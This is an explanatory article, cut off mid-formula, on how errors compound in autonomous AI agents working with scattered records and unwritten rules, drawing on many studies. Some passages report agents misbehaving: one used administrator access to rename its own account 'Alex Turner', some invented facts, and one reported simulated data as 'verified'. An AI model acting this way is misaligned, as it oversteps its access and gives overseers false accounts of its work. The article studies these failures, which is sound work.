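# Autonomous AI agents on fragmented data and ungoverned processes: how errors scale and which guardrails reduce them

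## What are autonomous agents, fragmented data and ungoverned processes?

An autonomous AI agent is a system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, carries out a task by taking actions in other software. Organisations use them to answer customers, change records, order goods and run computer infrastructure. Researchers have not settled on one definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer Anthropic, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. In a narrower sense, an agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until it stops.

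Autonomy comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of criteria and benchmarks, treats it as the ability to operate without human intervention and distinguishes it from capability, or how well the agent performs on tests. A mediocre agent can have much more autonomy than a very capable one whose owner makes it ask before every step.

### The agent loop

A manufacturer might instruct an AI purchasing agent to keep four weeks' supply of a ball bearing in the warehouse. The agent's model can only read input and produce text, so the software around it, the harness, does everything else. The harness first assembles the model's input: the instruction, the date, and a list of available tools. One tool reads stock levels, one reports past consumption, one reads prices and one places orders.

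The model responds with a tool call, a short structured request for the stock of that bearing. The harness runs the request against the warehouse system and adds the result, 120 units, to the input. The model then requests the consumption figure, which is 90 units a week. Four weeks' supply is 360 units, so the stock is 240 short. The model requests the price, gets €4.10, and calls the ordering tool for 240 units at a total of €984. The supplier's system confirms the order, the model writes a closing note, and the loop ends. A run is one attempt at a task, from first step to last. The harness can also enforce limits, such as a maximum number of tool calls.

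A chatbot with the same numbers would have recommended 240 units, and a person would have read the recommendation before entering the order, which served as a check even if nobody thought of it as one. Conventional purchasing software places orders without a person, but it follows steps a programmer fixed beforehand, such as ordering 240 units when stock falls below 150. If the supplier renames a column in its price file, such a program will usually halt with an error, whereas an agent may well find another column that seems to fit and carry on. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also means that nobody knows in advance which systems a given run will read, or in what order.

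### Scattered records and unwritten rules

Data are fragmented when several systems hold records of the same thing that differ in format, definition or freshness. The manufacturer's purchasing system lists the bearing at €4.10, last year's contract price, while the supplier's current price file lists it at €4.70. Neither entry has metadata (data about the record itself, such as its age, source and version). An agent that queries the purchasing system gets a valid-looking price and uses it. This is a silent error, meaning a wrong result or action with no error message or expression of doubt.

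Mismatches of identity and timing are as common as mismatches of price. The data analyst Mohan Krishna Mannava gives examples of both in *Context is Key* (2026), an opinion piece for members of INFORMS, the operations-research society. In one, the number 47392 appears as a customer in the sales system, an account in billing and a contact elsewhere, and these may or may not be the same person. He also mentions stock systems that update only every four hours, so a "current" level can be hours old.

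An ungoverned process has no current written procedure, named owner, set permissions or record of past actions. At the manufacturer, orders above €1,000 need the finance manager's agreement, but nobody wrote this rule down. It goes back to an old dispute, and one experienced buyer applies it from memory. The agent works through that buyer's login, so the ordering system accepts any amount the agent submits.

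The two problems make each other worse. The order for 240 bearings costs €1,128 at the true price of €4.70, which is above the limit for approval, but the agent sees a total of €984 at the old price, which is below it. So even if the manufacturer writes the approval rule into the agent's instructions, the agent won't seek approval, because it calculates the total from a stale record.

The buyer would probably have caught this. She would have remembered a letter about a price increase, found €4.10 suspiciously low, and phoned the supplier or asked a colleague. No procedure lists these steps and no system records them, so an organisation can hand the job to an agent without noticing that it has dropped them. Mannava similarly writes that people know "revenue" has different meanings in different systems, quarter-end figures take time to settle, and strange numbers should be checked. He writes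 that agents have none of this built-in knowledge.

Some models do question an odd result and check again, much as a human buyer might, and newer ones presumably do so more often. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI tested models from late 2025 on 150 tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts, which the firm had built. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", but the database listed the brand as "VortexLabs". Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max searched for the name with the space, found nothing, and told the customer that the shop did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same empty result, but treated it as odd and searched again by product name.

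An empty search result shows an agent that information is missing, but the agent cannot tell that a price of €4.10 is out of date unless it has something to compare it with. The buyer remembers the letter about the price increase or has it in her inbox, and the agent cannot work out its contents from the purchasing system. In *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), one engineer says that comparing developers with agents is unfair, "since the agents do not have all the information." An agent can ask a colleague only if somebody has given it a way to ask and the colleague answers. Agents do ask when they can. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic adds that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

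### How organisations deploy agents

Few organisations give an agent as much freedom as the purchasing example suggests. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Measuring Agents in Production*, first released in December 2025. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had a system in production or in a pilot. The survey results below cover those 86, though often far fewer answered a given question because every question was optional.

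Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. The purchasing run above took four tool calls, so many deployed agents would reach a human at about the point where it placed the order. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the developers had set the sequence of work in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and it makes its own decisions only within each stage. This design is closer to conventional automation than the word "autonomous" implies. Only one team allowed open-ended exploration, and only in a sandbox, an isolated test environment.

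Teams rely mainly on people to evaluate their agents. Of 31 respondents, 74% had experts, operators or users check outputs, 52% had a second language model grade them, and 42% applied fixed rules (respondents could choose more than one method). Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, which is a curated set of tasks with known right answers. For many tasks, teams learn the right answer late or never. For example, an insurance AI agent's mistake shows up long after the run, as a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient.

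Among difficulties, 38% ranked core technical performance first, which covers reliability, robustness and scale, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. In interviews, seven teams said they lacked adequate tests and relied on expert review while they built some. Five reported more errors as tasks grew complex, especially where the system combined different kinds of data. Five, including some of the teams already counted, struggled to connect agents to older systems with existing security and compliance requirements.

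Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through their own professional networks, and mostly in the Americas. Some of the researchers work at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and the funders include Amazon, Google and SAP. They say the percentages are not fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The sample includes only systems that reached a pilot or production, so we can't tell from it whether short runs and human checks helped them get there, because teams whose agents failed may have been just as careful.

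No one appears to have repeated the study in 2026, but other sources give some idea of what has changed, most clearly in programming. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. The longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, before shortening somewhat, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns against 5%, so they had moved from approving steps in advance to watching and interrupting when needed. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from jellyfishresearch, apparently the newsletter of a company that sells engineering analytics, later put the top 0.1% of agents at more than an hour, with light supervision in over 80% of long turns.

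Less has changed outside that leading edge. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about agents in software engineering. Seven companies regularly used nothing more advanced than assistants, one ran several agents together, and four gave agents bounded tasks such as reviewing code or analysing logs. All four had a person at least verify the output. One recurring obstacle was that requirements, architecture documents and regulations were kept in separately maintained sources. At one company, ordinary document search worked for direct questions but not for questions that cut across those sources. The sample is small and leans towards firms already interested in AI, so if anything it should overstate adoption.

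Three figures from these debates look like confirmation of one another and are not:

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 data | 74% | respondents who use people to evaluate their agent |
| Anthropic, 2025–26 data | 73% | tool calls that appear to have a person involved in some way |
| Dynatrace, 2026 | 69% | agent decisions that a person verifies, according to the companies |

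Anthropic's figure comes from nearly a million tool calls by its customers' software, almost half of which concern programming. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls and put irreversible actions at 0.8%. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites the survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. That survey also found that about half of large enterprises' agent projects were at the proof-of-concept or pilot stage. The analyst firm Gartner forecasts that up to 40% of enterprise applications will include agents by the end of 2026 and that companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) quotes a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% reported mature governance for them.

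### Failed pilots and the blame on data

The best-known figure for failed AI projects, 95%, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report for NANDA, an MIT project that builds infrastructure for networks of agents. The report draws on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of some 300 public AI initiatives. According to the report, 60% of organisations had evaluated a custom or task-specific generative AI tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had implemented one successfully. The 95% includes every organisation without a successful implementation, and most of these had never run a pilot. Of the organisations that had run one, a quarter succeeded.

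The definition of success was also demanding and subjective. A tool succeeded if users or executives had reported a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. The appendix defines success differently, as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable indicators and a return on investment measured six months later. Challapally and colleagues concede that six months may be too short for complex systems. A tool that only saved some time, or that would pay off the following year, counted as a failure. Many of these tools were also not agents.

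The number spread through an article in *Fortune*, where Estrada (2025) wrote that about 5% of pilot programmes achieve rapid revenue acceleration and said this was based on 150 interviews, nearly three times the real number. Rob Wiblin, in a 2026 critique for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the 5% may represent only two or three companies. Three successes among 52 organisations are consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 16%, at 95% confidence. Wiblin also calls the one-in-four success rate "very impressive", but that figure is even less certain, because three successes in about ten pilots are consistent with a true rate of 7% to 65%. He notes that the people behind the report develop or sell agent frameworks, and that it recommends buying that kind of product from outside vendors.

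Whatever it is worth, the NANDA report is no evidence against bad data. Challapally and colleagues list data among the "myths" about what holds AI back. The barrier their respondents rated highest was unwillingness to adopt new tools. Mannava, who blames data for most failures, nevertheless has an article with the 95% figure in its title among his references. (One could argue that "misalignment with day-to-day operations", which the report does blame, is partly a matter of unwritten process. The interviews do not settle it.)

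The evidence that poor data holds back AI projects comes instead from surveys by companies with something to sell. Mannava cites UiPath, which makes automation software, for the claim that data quality is the main reason pilots fail. He also cites a survey by Informatica, which sells data management, in which 43% of organisations named data quality and readiness as their top obstacle. In the newest example, from November 2026, *AI projects stalling because organisations aren't data-ready* (Page, 2026) reports that more than 86% of companies in a survey by Iron Mountain, which sells information management, had delays or cancellations over data concerns in the past year. Only 38% of these were significant delays or outright cancellations, and the rest were smaller delays.

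The commercial interest behind these surveys is a reason for caution, but their design would be a problem whoever ran them. They collect opinions about causes, and a manager whose project stalled may find it easier to blame the data than the choice of tool or her own planning. A chief data officer will naturally see the data problems first. More importantly, the published figures have no comparison group. Most large organisations have messy data, including those whose projects went well. If 80% of both the successes and the failures had the same defects, the defects would not explain why some projects failed. The interviews by Pan and colleagues and by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues are better evidence that scattered data cause problems, because engineers described particular systems and what went wrong with them. But these are also self-reports, and they don't measure the size of the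 effect. Measuring it requires a test that changes only the data and keeps the agent and the tasks constant.

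## How does one error grow within a single agent's run?

The simplest estimate treats a run as a chain of steps that all have to succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n succeed is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 50-step task 61% and a 100-step task 37%.

The same formula gives the length of task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives this length as ln(s)/ln(p), where s is the success rate, p is the accuracy per step and ln is the natural logarithm. An agent has a 50% chance of finishing a task of 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and of about 346 steps at 99.8%. This gain of less than one percentage point per step would hardly show in a test of short tasks, but it makes the manageable task five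 times as long.

The benefit of repairing errors also compounds over a run. Suppose 1% of steps introduce an error, and a check after each step repairs 80% of errors and never spoils a correct step. Then only 0.2% of steps leave an error behind, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without one rises from 37% to 82% (0.998¹⁰⁰). On a 10-step task, the same check raises the chance only from 90% to 98%.

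The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant, that steps are independent, and that one unrepaired error ruins the run. Sinha and colleagues use it only as an illustration, and none of these assumptions quite holds for real agents. Many errors are harmless. For example, an agent that mistypes a part number, gets no result and searches again loses only one step.

### The shape of the decline

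Even so, the curve is often about right. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares three curve shapes across 10,664 runs on tasks of varying length. The formula's shape fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The other eight showed a threshold or cliff, where strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical task length and then dropped. Testing an agent only on short tasks can miss this drop.

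Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured a task's length by the time a person needs for it. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than those on which they succeeded half the time. If the error rate were constant, the ratio would be ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or about three. The models therefore did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant error rate matched to their 50% success length would predict.

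Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant failure rate explains these data. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes this newer conclusion but argues that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern.

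Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and agents make errors on 0.2% of steps in easy tasks and 2% in hard ones, for an average of 1.1%. After 100 steps, 82% of runs on easy tasks are still free of errors, but only 13% of runs on hard tasks are. The average error rate among these error-free runs is now 0.45% per step, although no single run's error rate has changed. Success rates by task length can't distinguish this effect from an agent that becomes more reliable during a run, so someone has to examine the individual steps.

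### Errors that follow errors

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, with labels for individual steps in the first two fields. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

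So steps are far from independent. The software-engineering figures imply that about 4.8% of all steps are wrong. If those errors fell at random, 37% of 20-step runs would contain none, but because errors cluster, the share is about 54%. Putting an agent's average error rate into the formula therefore underestimates both how many runs are error-free and how badly the others go wrong.

The clusters don't prove that one error causes the next. Hard tasks produce many errors even when none causes another, and one false belief can cause several wrong steps. To test whether one error causes the next, researchers have to insert errors deliberately.

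Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that requires almost no skill. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. In every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They scored each addition separately, whatever total it started from, so the drop was not just old mistakes carried forward. A model whose input contains its own errors becomes more likely to make new ones, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories better than smaller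 models did, but they were no better at handling histories that contained errors.

The effect vanished in Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which are trained to reason at length before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. The leading models now reason this way, so self-conditioning in its original form may be mostly a weakness of older models. But whether thinking removes the effect may also depend on the task. The thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers, and in this task they didn't need to, because the dictionary and all the words were still in their context.

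Wrong work on the very problem at hand is harder to ignore. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect draft solutions and told them to check each draft before solving the problem afresh. On competition mathematics, most of the open-weight models lost roughly 10 to 20 points. The small GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% on one set of problems with a single wrong draft. Stronger models suffered much less: GPT-5 went from 88% to 82% on one set, and Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing on two of four. In further tests on open-weight models, a plain statement that the draft was wrong didn't restore the lost accuracy. (The researchers chose problems that models sometimes got wrong, so the drop on easier work is probably smaller.)

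Removing a mistake from an agent's history can lead to more errors if the mistake remains in the data the agent is working on. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* with two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers work at Salesforce, which sells AI agents. They took 319 unfinished runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, and let the two models continue from that point. With the history unchanged, the models got 50% of the next few entries right. When the researchers rewrote the history to show the correct value but left the wrong one in the grid, accuracy fell to 44%. When they left the mistake visible and added a note with the correct value, accuracy rose to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

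Most of that gain came from the correct value itself, which the software around a real agent often won't have. A note that only flagged the error brought no clear improvement. The loss from the rewritten history suggests that an agent uses its history partly as a description of the systems it is changing, and that a cleaned-up but false history is worse than an accurate one that includes mistakes. A second test, with a simulated set of everyday apps, supports this. When a database change had not taken effect, the models completed 28% of tasks if the agent's history contained a success message and 45% if it contained a failure message.

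### How often agents repair their own mistakes

The repair rate of 80% in the opening calculation is higher than the rates researchers have measured for agents without help. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs. Agents corrected 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks, typically within two steps, and 32.8% on web tasks, typically within three. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step run would have a 64% chance of success with the desktop repair rate and a 51% chance with the web rate. Repair rates also varied considerably between models. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 66%. Models from late 2026 presumably do better still. All the web runs came from one older set-up with GPT-5, so the gap between desktop and web may be due more to that set-up than to websites.

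Fixing only some errors seems to help little. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they had fixed every error, 18% of those in which they had fixed some, and 21% of those in which they had fixed none. Hard tasks could explain part of this, but we would also expect this pattern if a single remaining error is usually enough to make a run fail.

Agents' apparent self-correction often depends on feedback from outside the model. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software-engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet still solved the task in 72%, because a failed test or an error message exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong, but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to poorer feedback, though the tasks also differed. When nothing visibly broke, agents caught their own first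 mistake in only about one run in seven. The manufacturer's ordering system accepts any amount the agent submits, so it gives no such feedback.

Feedback can also come too late. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs by coding agents, of which 1,184 failed. The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. It received the first error only at step 23, when it tried to save the finished work to the repository.

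Errors were common in successful runs too, and 71% of those runs recovered from at least one. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to a signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before recovery became impossible. The gap is somewhat exaggerated because successful runs never reach that point, which gives agents more time to respond. These runs also used models from 2025.

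### Ninety-five failed runs

An agent can make an error early and then do nothing else that looks like one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking up Alex in the directory. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

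The step-success formula explains little about such a run, because two actions caused the damage and the 81 turns of waiting resulted from the failure. Failures can lengthen runs, which partly explains why long runs fail more often. The agent twice had contrary evidence on its screen and did not act on it. Resetting the agent to an earlier point would not have fixed the account, because the chat system had stored the new name.

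Wang and colleagues at Villanova University looked for similar patterns in 95 failed runs from two public collections, in which several agents work together and can pass errors to one another. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the larger collection (88 runs), this fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. Across all 95 runs, the most common faults were wrong decisions despite adequate information (42%) and invented facts or results (26%).

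In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Sometimes an agent mentioned the evidence and carried on, as when a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan based on the same false belief. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so a restart would have repeated it.

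Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they appear because the study covers only failed runs. If an agent had found and removed the error, its run would most likely have succeeded and been left out of the sample, so the finding that no response removed the error is nearly guaranteed by the study's design. The study also does not compare these runs with successful ones, in which agents may also ignore a good deal of contrary evidence. The 72% figure does show that a failing run often already contains the information needed to stop it, which an independent reviewer could find.

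The method has limits. A language model, Claude, annotated all the runs, and the researchers report no human check of its annotations. The point where it marked an error as starting fell within one step of earlier human labels in 59% of 88 runs. The runs come from collections published in 2025, mostly of questions and programming tasks in isolated test environments, and none changed a shared or outside system. Some were hardly agent failures. In 26 of the 58 hand-built runs in the larger collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of these the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

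### Sorting the failures

Researchers have also listed the ways agents fail, and their lists differ a lot. MAST, a widely used taxonomy from 2025, has 14 types, mainly for systems of several agents. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) identifies 65 types from 397 cases in the research literature and 1,196 on the code-sharing site GitHub. By its count, 63% of the GitHub cases have no counterpart in MAST. The literature focuses on planning and reasoning, while the GitHub cases mostly involve tools, interfaces and infrastructure. Li and colleagues warn that this difference may reflect what people report. People are more likely to notice and report a crash than a wrong figure.

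Fine distinctions are also hard to apply consistently. Rahman and colleagues used two language models as judges to sort 6,967 mistakes into 78 types and 10 broad families. The judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.66 for the family but only 0.30 for the exact type. The broad results are more useful. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 45% of mistakes, but about two-thirds of them resulted from something earlier in the run, whereas most reasoning errors were new. A team that counts failed commands in its logs will therefore mostly count the effects of earlier problems. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with the MAST label "incorrect verification", which fitted 44 of their runs and covered five different kinds of original fault.

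Zhao and colleagues sorted failures by the cause of the decisive error, which is the most relevant scheme for an organisation with scattered data. In 58% of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. In 33% it lacked knowledge or skill, and in 9% something in the environment blocked it. The most common single cause, at 31%, was a false premise, an assumption the agent acted on without checking.

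The purchasing agent also acted on a false premise when it used last year's price for the bearings. But Rahman and colleagues count a step as wrong only if it was wrong given the evidence available at the time, and by that standard the agent made no mistake. Their error rates therefore leave out errors that come from the records themselves.

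## Why can errors spread further across many runs and many agents?

A wrong price in one order costs the manufacturer little. The loss becomes large when the agent repeats the mistake in every order until somebody notices. A simple formula gives the size of this exposure:

expected loss = decisions per day × share wrong × days until detection × cost per error

Suppose a human buyer places 40 orders a day and gets 3% of them wrong, each error costs €50, and the company finds errors after five days. The expected loss before detection is 40 × 0.03 × 5 × €50, or €300. An agent that places 2,000 orders a day and gets only 1% wrong would lose €5,000 over the same five days, but fifty human buyers placing as many orders would lose €15,000. Automation therefore reduces the loss if the company had 2,000 orders a day to place anyway, but may increase it if the company places more orders because each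 one costs less to place.

Each factor can move in either direction. Volume usually rises, since an agent works at night and costs little per order, but the harness can cap the number of orders per day. The share of wrong orders falls where people's errors came from tiredness or typing, and rises where people relied on knowledge the agent lacks, such as the buyer's letter about the price increase. Detection slows when nobody reads individual orders any more, but it can speed up because software can compare every order with its invoice on the day the invoice arrives. The cost per error rises when orders go out immediately instead of waiting until the afternoon, and falls if the agent places small orders often instead of large ones rarely.

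The factors also affect one another. If a fault affects every order, someone will probably notice within hours, but a fault that affects 1% of orders can go on for months. At 2,000 orders a day, the first fault would spoil 1,000 orders in half a day, and the second would spoil 1,200 in 60 days.

### One fault behind many errors

The formula gives an average, but risks can differ widely even when the average is the same. Suppose an agent places 2,000 orders a day and gets each one wrong independently with probability 3%. On average, 60 orders a day are wrong. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day is from the average, is √(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 8. On roughly 95% of days, between 45 and 75 orders are wrong.

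Now suppose all the orders depend on one price file, which is faulty on 3% of days, or about 11 days a year. On those days all 2,000 orders are wrong, and on other days none are. This is a shared-cause error, in which many decisions are wrong at once because they depend on the same faulty record, rule or model. The average is still 60 wrong orders a day, but the standard deviation is 2,000 × √(0.03 × 0.97), or about 341.

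Most real cases are somewhere in between. Suppose each of n orders has a probability p of containing an error, and the correlation between errors in any two orders is ρ. The variance of the number of errors (the square of the standard deviation) is then np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to see in any pair of orders, yet it raises the standard deviation from 8 to 35.

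Both agents would score 97% in an accuracy report. A pilot of 20 working days has a 54% chance of containing no faulty day, and the agent with the shared fault would then show no errors. Checking more orders from the same day doesn't help find the shared fault. A sample of 50 orders has a 78% chance of including at least one independent error, but on 97% of days even a check of all 2,000 orders would miss the shared fault. The useful sample size is the number of days, price files or model versions tested, not the number of orders.

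Each error may also cost more when there are many of them. A warehouse can probably cope with 60 wrong deliveries, but 2,000 might fill it or exhaust the company's credit. However, a shared fault is easier to find and fix, because any single order reveals it and one correction removes the cause of all 2,000 errors. A person who checks one order against the supplier's current price each morning, before the rest go out, would prevent nearly all of the loss from a shared fault but almost none from independent errors.

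Agents in different organisations can fail for the same reason, since many companies use the same few models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested this in simulated financial markets. When misleading information circulated, markets with language-model traders had a tracking error five to seven times that of a baseline with only random noise, because the models failed at the same time. The simulations did not test whether the effect persists as the number of traders grows.

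### How an error passes from one agent to another

Many systems divide work among several agents, so that one agent's output becomes part of another's input. At the manufacturer, one agent might forecast demand, another order parts to match, and a third update the budget. If the forecast is wrong, the other two can do their jobs correctly and still produce a wrong order and a wrong budget. Errors also compound over the steps of a single run, but when work passes between agents, the receiving agent often sees only a summary of the earlier work and has less chance of spotting the mistake.

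*From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and tracked the share of agents that adopted it. In a chain, the error spread one agent at a time. In denser networks, an agent can receive the same claim from several others. If each has a probability q of convincing it, the probability that at least one of k agents does so is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q at 30%, three agents repeating the claim would convince it 66% of the time, even if all three got the claim from the same source.

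Agents can weigh the information they receive if they know how reliable it is. In a small test, *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) gave the model Grok 4.3 correct information of its own and a wrong report from another agent, each with a stated reliability. The wrong report was rated 0.80. The model adopted it when its own information was rated 0.74 or 0.78, answered "unsure" when both were rated 0.80, and kept its own information when that was rated 0.82 or higher. This behaviour is sensible, but the result then depends on whether the ratings are accurate and reach the next agent intact.

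Caveats often get lost when agents pass information to each other. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated office workflows to find failures that arise between agents. The researchers work at LMU Munich, the University of Notre Dame and Microsoft, which sells agent software. In one workflow, a finance manager says in a meeting that he personally leans towards an 18% discount for a customer. Only the pricing committee can approve the discount, and it has not seen the request. The agents pass the manager's comment on through a summary, a customer record, a forecast and finally an email to the customer.

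Of 146 first summaries, 137 misstated how tentative the manager's view was. The customer record made this worse because its status field offered only four values, and none of them meant "one manager is inclined to agree". In 38 of 150 runs, the email to the customer was wrong about whether the discount had been approved or was awaiting approval. Later agents caught 60 of the 96 cases in which wrong information appeared during a handoff, 35 of them at the point where a sales agent decided whether to send the email.

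### What the amplification figures measure

The layout of a system determines which agents see one another's work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent layouts. In the independent layout, agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralised layout, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results. In the decentralised layout, peers debate over several rounds. The hybrid layout has a coordinator and also lets the other agents talk to one another. The researchers work at MIT and at Google, which sells models and agent software.

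The current version of the paper covers 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark. Every layout had the same tools and the same total computing budget, so each member of a team had less to work with than a single agent. The paper reports several error figures that seem to contradict one another. Later work, such as Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, quotes 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised ones as error-amplification factors. The other figures are much smaller because they measure different things:

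| Measure, compared with a single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work attributed to coordination failures, estimated from the text in the logs | 17.2 times | 4.4 times |
| Failed tasks, calculated from the average success rates | 1.18 times | 1.01 times |
| Rate of factual errors | 4.6% higher | 22.7% lower (average of all three layouts with checking) |

The figure of 17.2 does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because a single agent failed 53% of the tasks and 17 times that would be more than 900%. Banu's own theorem caps the failure ratio for independent agents at the number of agents, which was three here. Kim and colleagues encourage the misreading by writing that individual mistakes "cascade to the final output" in such systems.

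The 17.2 figure is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra work. The independent agents took only 58% more turns than a single agent, and the paper classifies none of their errors as coordination failures, because they never coordinate. The figure also did not significantly predict success once the analysis controlled for other features of the layout.

For an organisation choosing a layout, the ratio of failed tasks is the most useful of these numbers. The paper puts it at about 1.1 to 1.3, but its average success rates imply 1.18 for independent agents and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other three layouts. On average, teams whose members check one another were about as reliable as one agent, and independent agents, which do no checking, were somewhat less reliable. The result for independent agents may already be out of date, because when the researchers tried three newer models on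 web research, independent agents did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 but better with both Gemini 3 models.

### An error given to one agent or to all

Kim and colleagues varied the team layout but did not control which errors occurred. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran each question twice with the same set-up, once with an error they had inserted and once without. In some runs only one agent received the error, and in others every agent that read the shared input did. They tested six team layouts and three open Qwen models on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

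Giving an error to one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 points on average, while giving the same error to all agents lowered it by 16 to 27 points. Agents can correct another agent's error only if they have better information. The largest model had the highest accuracy without errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when every agent received the error. In one layout, a smaller model's accuracy fell from 38% to 8%. Part of the difference between giving the error to one agent and to all of them arises because more agents received bad information, but a faulty record in a shared database also gives many agents bad information.

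Yu and colleagues also built a model, called REPA, to predict how far an error will travel. For every agent, a language model acting as observer scores how much the agent's input and output differ between the paired runs. The scores go from 0 to 1 on each of four types of error, including factual errors and hallucinations. REPA then fits two relationships for each agent:

input difference = A × (differences arriving from the source and from other agents)

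output difference = M × input difference

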